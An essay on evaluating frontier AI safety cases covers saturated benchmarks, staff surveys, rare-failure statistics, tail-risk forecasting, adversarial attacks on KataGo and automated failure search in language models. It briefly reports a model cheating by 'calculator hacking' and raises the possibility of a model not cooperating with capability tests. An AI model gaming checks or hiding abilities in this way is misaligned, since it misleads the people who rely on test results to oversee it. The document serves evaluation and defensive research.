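A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on. They are that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (an inability argument), that safeguards would stop it (a control argument), and that it is unlikely to try (an alignment argument).

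An inability argument needs an upper bound, and tests do not prove one. The developer also has to assume, for example, that its testers elicited nearly everything the model can do and that nobody will soon find a much better way to use it. Mahran argues that if the only evidence is the model's behaviour, the developer must also assume that the model cooperated with the tests. These assumptions may all be true, but the developer has to support them separately.

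The argument also needs a definite level that the model must stay below. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies often defined their thresholds with words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them.

For some years, developers could reasonably treat low benchmark scores as a substitute for proof that a model lacked an ability, but they are losing this substitute as models approach the maximum scores. Harder benchmarks take so long to build that models may already have mastered one by the time it is ready.

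Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

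Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people thought the model met the threshold. But five had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest one, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. Anthropic said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the results toward lower risk, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard.

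The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Staff who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as staff who put it at 1%. The survey could therefore suggest that full automation was less likely than not, but not that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The heading above the key question may also have encouraged low answers, because it referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

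METR also objected that even if a perfect survey ruled out full automation of research, AI could still speed up research enormously, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside Anthropic's report and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

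### How later system cards make the case

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues partly by comparing the model with others. It says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It also describes Opus 5 as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's researchers.

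Comparing a new model with one already assessed is a sensible way to avoid repeating a full assessment, but the new conclusion can only be as good as the old one, and it depends on tests that can still distinguish the two models. If each new model is slightly stronger than the last, a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of how well the model could run influence campaigns. Anthropic tested a version without the usual refusals, and it scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appears saturated and relies on simulation. The score therefore doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test or how well the campaigns would work on real people.

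OpenAI has been unable to make an inability argument for cyberattacks. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the critical level.

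Successes are enough to show that a model has reached a threshold like this, so the asymmetry is a problem only for a developer who wants to show that a model has not reached it. If the model has the ability, better tests will not help the developer, because an accurate test will reveal it. OpenAI therefore had to justify releasing Astra on other grounds, such as safeguards.

### Estimating ability from saturated tests

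A saturated benchmark may still contain useful evidence. Two models can both answer every question correctly, even though one goes straight to the solution and the other makes several false starts first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict how well the models would do on harder tasks.

The researchers recreated saturation using older models. They grouped models by the half-year they were released in and used each group to make predictions about the next. The main test covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, with seven or eight earlier reference models for each group. The tasks came from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. If the three best reference models all solved a task, they counted it as saturated. They used the remaining, harder tasks to measure each model's actual ability,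 applying the ability-difficulty curve from the first section.

They then tried to predict this ability from transcripts of the saturated tasks, which include a model's reasoning and tool use. They used only transcripts of correct solutions, so the predictions could not depend on how many answers a model got right. In the best method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. The researchers converted these judgements into an ability estimate using the reference models, whose abilities they knew. As a baseline, they assigned every target model the average ability of the reference models.

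The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, where lower is better:

| Field | Baseline | Comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Comparing transcripts reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3. Squaring exaggerates the improvement. In the units of the ability scale, the typical error fell from about 1.17 to 0.51, a factor of 2.3. An error of 0.51 is small enough for the estimates to be useful. With a slope of 1 on the ability-difficulty curve, it means that a model that seemed to have a 50% chance of success on a task might really have a 62% chance.

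However, the baseline was easy to beat. It gave new models the average of the previous half-year's models, which tends to be too low because new models are usually better. A forecast that continued the trend would have been harder to beat. In separate analyses of the four fields, the improvement was statistically significant only for coding and cybersecurity.

Hiding the models' reasoning made the method's errors three to four times as large in every field except mathematics, where the increase was not significant. This is a practical problem because the companies with the strongest models usually do not publish the reasoning. Even without the reasoning, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models that the researchers tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its errors also did not grow when the target models were much more capable than the reference models,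 which suggests that it may also work on the next generation.

The predictions were much worse for a new kind of model. A separate test on older models used models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of models from early 2025, which included the first reasoning models in the sample. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three models without reasoning and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The predictions for the reasoning models were all too low, by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. With a slope of 1, a reasoning model predicted to solve a task half the time would actually solve it 89–95% of the time. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, but it was still far larger than for the other models.

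The method gives an estimate and not an upper bound because it relies on a relationship between transcripts and ability that held for earlier models, and nothing in the transcripts guarantees that it will hold for the next one. When the relationship broke down, the method greatly underestimated the new models, which is the dangerous direction for an error. A safety case could add a margin for error, but a margin based on the models of 2024 would have been far too small for those of early 2025. The researchers were also predicting measured performance, which better elicitation might have raised.

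Still, a developer whose only other evidence is a perfect score has good reason to read the transcripts. In Mahran's terms, an examiner who reads them is sharper than one who only counts right answers.

### Other evidence about limits

An uplift study randomly assigns people to do a task with or without AI and compares the results, as in the experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. For some dangers this is more relevant than a benchmark, because it measures how much more people can achieve with the system's help. But a study can take months, and Gringras and Salahshoor note that the leading companies release new models every few weeks or months. The result also depends on how well the participants use AI, and more skilled or determined users might get more out of the same model. So an uplift study that finds little effect, like a test the model fails, doesn't rule out a larger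 effect.

Expert judgement is faster than testing, and experts can take into account things that no test measures. Outside experts may lack important information about a new model, while a company's own staff have it but also have an interest in the answer. Neither group is necessarily well calibrated. METR's randomised trials with software developers led it to doubt that people can accurately report how AI affects their work. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, as they did on FrontierMath. If a survey is the only evidence, METR recommends asking more people, using neutral wording and letting respondents give any percentage, or at least offering an option such as "<1% chance".

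Companies can also let outside assessors see confidential information. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report is an early example. Anthropic showed METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations and some results of its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR learned from this material that one of the 16 staff had never answered the key question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The terms of this pilot allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, but Anthropic did not ask for any redactions.

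Such reviews have since become more common. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to a separate METR assessment, also from November 2026, of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

Inside access helps assessors, but they still have to infer what a model cannot do from what it has not done. METR found Anthropic's confidential information helpful, but it needed other evidence before it could agree that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. That evidence came from METR's own tests and from months of public use without any credible report of the model largely automating a dangerous field of research. Assessors don't have evidence from public use when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

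## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

Before release, developers depend mainly on their own tests, which run the system far fewer times than people will use it. The fifth premise is that tests of ordinary size reveal little about rare failures, as simple arithmetic shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

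(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n trials in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a failure and 0.0003% after 1,000,000. If people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail 3,000 times a day after passing the smaller test and three times a day after passing the larger one. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

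*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of whether models produce harmful output. The largest test it covers has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result only rules out failure rates above 0.14%, or about one in 700. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes almost 3,000 prompts. A model that produced harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would have a 73% chance of a perfect result on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. That result would still make a rate of 1% or more unlikely.

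### Driving and flight software

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026.

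Cars exactly as safe as people would cause about three deaths over that distance, so they would have a 5% chance of passing. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

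The standard for flight software is far stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

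Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the standard, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no idea how reliable the program is, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure before giving the program an even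 chance of lasting another billion.

Other evidence could justify starting with more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it usually adds little. They estimate that if n earlier products made with the same methods all met the requirement, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no good way to measure how similar two programs are.

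Language models are faster to test than flight software because testers can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for a flight to end. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can measure very high reliability when a system receives few inputs in use and those inputs can be tried quickly. Three million trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, are feasible if a program can mark the answers. A person who needed five minutes to mark each answer would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

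The fifth premise is therefore correct for tests of the usual size, but larger tests could rule out rarer failures. The premise also applies to systems below human level. Testing takes more work as systems improve, because their failures become rarer and their answers often take longer to check.

### When the rule gives too low a limit

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Tests of AI systems often violate all three assumptions.

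Test questions are not independent if they fall into groups of similar questions that a model tends to get all right or all wrong. If 1,000 questions consist of 100 such groups of ten, they amount to only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. Asking the same question ten times has a similar effect if the model's success depends mostly on the question.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of clustered failures in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% success. They changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, a fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures on this problem by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, occurred when that fraction was 2/7. In one version, it calculated 84 × 2/7 as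 12 instead of 24.

Clustering matters even when testers choose every trial independently, because the rule limits only the average failure rate. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one request in 10,000, and never fails on any other. Its average failure rate is 0.01%, and it has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests. But someone whose job consists of that kind of request will see it fail every time.

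Running two systems and comparing their answers catches fewer failures than it would if the systems failed independently. If each fails on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than this. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. AI models also share failures. When Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models several versions of the same elementary question, different models often failed on the same version.

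Developers can make trials resemble use by taking them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to predict how often each would occur after release. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

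This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecast can rank them well while getting each rate wrong. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation beat this assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most, by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues made their worst error on "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real conditions, such as tools that behave differently, rather than to changes in what users ask. Better engineering may therefore fix these errors.

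Even a perfect simulation would soon be out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while a model was in use than when a new model replaced it, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do any amount of damage. After any change, testers can count the earlier trials only if they have good reason to think the new version is no worse. If a developer updates its model every month, a year-long test will never apply to the model people are using.

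### Why METR reports no 99% time horizon

METR publishes the task lengths at which a system succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, but not 99%. METR explains that measuring the 99% length would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

By METR's formula, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 1 has a 99% horizon of two hours divided by 99, or about 73 seconds. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of tasks of that length, the system would have to complete 299 different ones without failing. The suite METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks of all lengths. METR runs each task six times, but the repeated runs are not independent trials.

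The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. This is plausible, but the remaining failures on very short tasks may have little to do with length. The formula assumes that a system's success rate approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so it cannot represent a failure that is equally likely on tasks of any length.

METR also warns that a 99% horizon would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. Like faulty answer keys, broken tasks distort results more as systems improve. If 1% of the tasks in a test are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the marking program, a system that fails on 0.1% of the sound tasks will appear to fail on 1.1%, eleven times its true rate. To measure a failure rate of 0.1%, testers therefore need a test with far fewer than one faulty task in a thousand.

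### How consistently AI agents perform

Existing tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, are far from that standard. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy significantly. It also made agents look less overconfident, because the faulty answer keys had led to confident, correct answers being marked wrong.

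The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made tools fail 20% of the time. They combined the results into twelve measures of consistency, robustness to such changes, how well agents predict their own success, and the harm done by mistakes.

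Over 24 months, overall reliability in this sense improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

The definition of consistency explains some of this. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2s − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a newer version that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, though any user would prefer the newer one. Because the measure shows how well one attempt predicts the next, a flat trend in consistency does not mean that agents fail as often as they did two years ago.

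Five attempts are too few to reveal rare failures. An agent that succeeds five times out of five on a task could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of five straight successes (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Testing more where failures are likely

Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by concentrating on inputs that are likely to cause failures, then weighting the results to match real use. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of use and a tester makes it 50% of the test. Each failure on it then counts as a fiftieth of a failure. When testers deliberately search for failures, they don't make this correction, so they can find a failure without learning how common it is.

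Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about ten million random trials. Kim and colleagues instead tested in rounds, each time choosing more inputs like those that had caused failures. In the best case, this reduced the number of trials needed for the same precision by a factor of 156. It also distinguished between models that an ordinary test would have ranked equal. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

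The method needs examples of failure, so Kim and colleagues left out pairs of model and problem with too few observed failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an earlier form of importance sampling, which often finds no input that triggers the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero.

Another approach is to break a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiply their probabilities. If one prompt in ten produces a long response, one in ten of those produces a very long response, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, then one prompt in a thousand produces an extremely long response. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce excessively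 long output, in some cases with only 200 trials. They note that the results do not show how often this happens in real use, because they generated their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of text fragments.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a harmful request in a test may still have had a small chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. For each test query, they measured the chance p that a response would show the unwanted behaviour, either from the probabilities the model gives to each word or by sampling many responses. They then converted p into a score that rises with it:

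ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share often lies close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score to expect among n queries is roughly the one that a share 1/n of queries exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

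ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Because a is negative, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected highest score by the same amount. In this invented example, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows and the formula supplies the others:

| Queries | Expected highest score | Chance that the riskiest query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
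| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The researchers tried this on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

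Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and only to queries of the same kind as those in the test. A developer who tests a system on a million queries before it receives ten billion from users would have to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000, and users would also send kinds of queries that were not in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that such forecasts are too low if the line curves upwards beyond the test, so that scores rise faster than expected. Forecasts can also be far too low if people use the system in a risky way that is too rare to appear in the test. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

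They found the same error with prompts that real users had written. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. These models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, but the result shows that the method can fail even on prompts that nobody designed to defeat it.

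More favourable results can depend on how researchers divide their data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 queries, made up of 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each. The researchers put a random 30% of the queries in the test and the rest in the simulated deployment. Almost every request would appear in both, so the experiment did not test the forecasts on an unfamiliar kind of request.

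Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models so that the highest scores in a small test would predict those in a much larger set. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the factor was 3.2. But the training set must be large enough to include the rare kinds of input, so the method doesn't protect against a kind that nobody has thought to include.

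## Searching for weaknesses in systems that beat people

Random tests tend to miss failures that happen only on rare kinds of input. Developers can find those inputs by searching for them, even when the system is far better than any person at the task. The clearest example is the board game Go, where researchers found a simple way to beat programs that the best human players almost never beat.

### Average and worst-case performance

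A system's average performance is its success rate on inputs from ordinary use, weighted by how often each occurs. Its worst-case performance is its success rate on the input it handles worst. The two can differ greatly, because failing on a rare input barely lowers the average.

Suppose a Go program wins 99% of ordinary games but always loses if a certain pattern appears on the board. If the pattern appears in a share r of its games, its win rate is

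W = 0.99 × (1 − r)

Ordinary opponents might produce the pattern once in 10,000 games, which gives the program a win rate, W, of 98.99%. Against an opponent who can produce it in 97% of games, the same program's W is about 3%.

There were good reasons to expect strong Go programs to have no such pattern. They play far above human level, and an opponent can only choose among the legal moves. They also learn from games against a copy of themselves that plays to win, so training should have exposed any weakness that was easy to exploit.

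### How researchers trained an opponent for KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. For a given position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The program then explores promising continuations, and the number of "visits" per move measures how deep this search goes. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

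In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run the network but didn't need to see inside it. An untrained adversary would never beat KataGo, so they started it against an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

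The first adversary they trained exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. Then they repeated the training, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training had taken, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It also worked on KataGo without the block:

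| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo but falls far short of fixing the weakness. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

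### How the weakness works on the board

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it by filling the remaining empty points next to it, which usually decides the game.

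In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started to surround KataGo's ring of stones at move 74 and needed more than a hundred moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

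The researchers confirmed that the ring shape was responsible by changing the colour of one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. This barely affected the real state of the game, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings, which are very rare in its training games. He adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake by default.

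The adversary is bad at Go. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. So a beginner can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every beginner. No rating scale can represent this, because ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones. Playing strength therefore did not reveal the weakness.

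### How people used it

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the method from records of the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on an online Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent. Others have since used the method against several other leading programs.

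The best player in the world has also beaten KataGo, by normal means. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, won by two games to one in July 2026, after losing the first game badly. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) explains that Shin received a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and then protecting his lead. Pelrine faced an older version of KataGo, but the difference between receiving two stones and giving nine is still very large.

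KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls that the weakness with rings first came to light in about 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs shared it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. People had not yet discovered that an opponent could force a ring to appear in almost every game.

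The Go case partly contradicts the claim that people cannot say where a system above human level will fail. After the search found the weakness, people could describe it in a sentence, exploit it by hand and teach novices to defend against the attack.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

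Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was Wu's method, which by then had run for a further year or more. In another, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the last, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network worked mainly by combining information from neighbouring points, which some people suspected was the cause. The table shows how often the defended programs lost:

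| Defence | Losses to attacks that already existed | Losses to a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | a few per cent | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs searched to different depths in these tests, so the figures do not show which defence is best. But all three seemed to work against the old attacks and failed against new ones. The new attacks also took fairly little computing. The attack on the first defence used 8% as much as the defence itself, and the attack on the second used 26%.

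Nearly all the successful attacks used rings again, varying in size, position or the stones inside. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had not learned a general idea of a ring that covered them all. One new kind of attack induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, a level at which KataGo is still superhuman. Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

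The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking a known attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. They therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a program with no exploitable weakness, though they have not shown that it would.

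Later work has reduced the problem but has not shown that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network. In 720 games that began with a ring on the board, the combined program lost 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a similar program of the older type. But the opponent was the original adversary from Wang and colleagues' study, which had not trained against the combined program. That adversary never beat the repaired KataGo, so by the same test that repair was a complete success.

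KataGo gained a transformer network in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is evidence about ordinary positions, but the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built could still be beaten with rings. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved" because there are too many combinations to cover with examples. To show that the weakness is gone, someone would have to train a new adversary against the current program on a large budget and still fail to beat it.

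The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a decoder, a program that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining the decoder on successful attacks cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of the successful attacks. Fixing one weakness therefore gives little information about whether others remain.

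### Automated searches in language models

Searching for failures is harder in a language model than in a Go program, because there is no board to limit the inputs and often no final score. Researchers have used other language models to automate much of the search. One model generates tasks, the model under test attempts them, and a program or another model marks the answers. Software then groups the results, and a model describes what the tasks in each group have in common.

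Lu, Hu and Clune call this automated capability discovery in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). They call the model that proposes tasks the scientist and the model under test the subject. In their main case study, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled both roles. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 tasks that counted as interestingly new. The researchers used a clustering program to sort these tasks into 25 groups based on how similar their descriptions were. The groups included puzzles, debugging, advanced mathematics and the interpretation of legal texts.

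This maps what a model can and cannot do, which would take people a long time. However, the scientist can only explore tasks that it generates. When the same model is both scientist and subject, it may miss the areas where it performs worst, much as KataGo rarely met rings in games against itself. Lu, Hu and Clune also tried using different models for the two roles, which should reduce this risk.

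A successor, *ProbeLLM* (2026), concentrates on failures. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method KataGo uses to choose moves. In testing, this search spends more attempts on the kinds of question that have already produced failures, while still trying some new kinds. ProbeLLM bases its judgements on verifiable evidence and groups related failures into "failure modes". The paper reports that it found a much wider range of failures than fixed benchmarks, and warns that people could use it to find ways of attacking a model.

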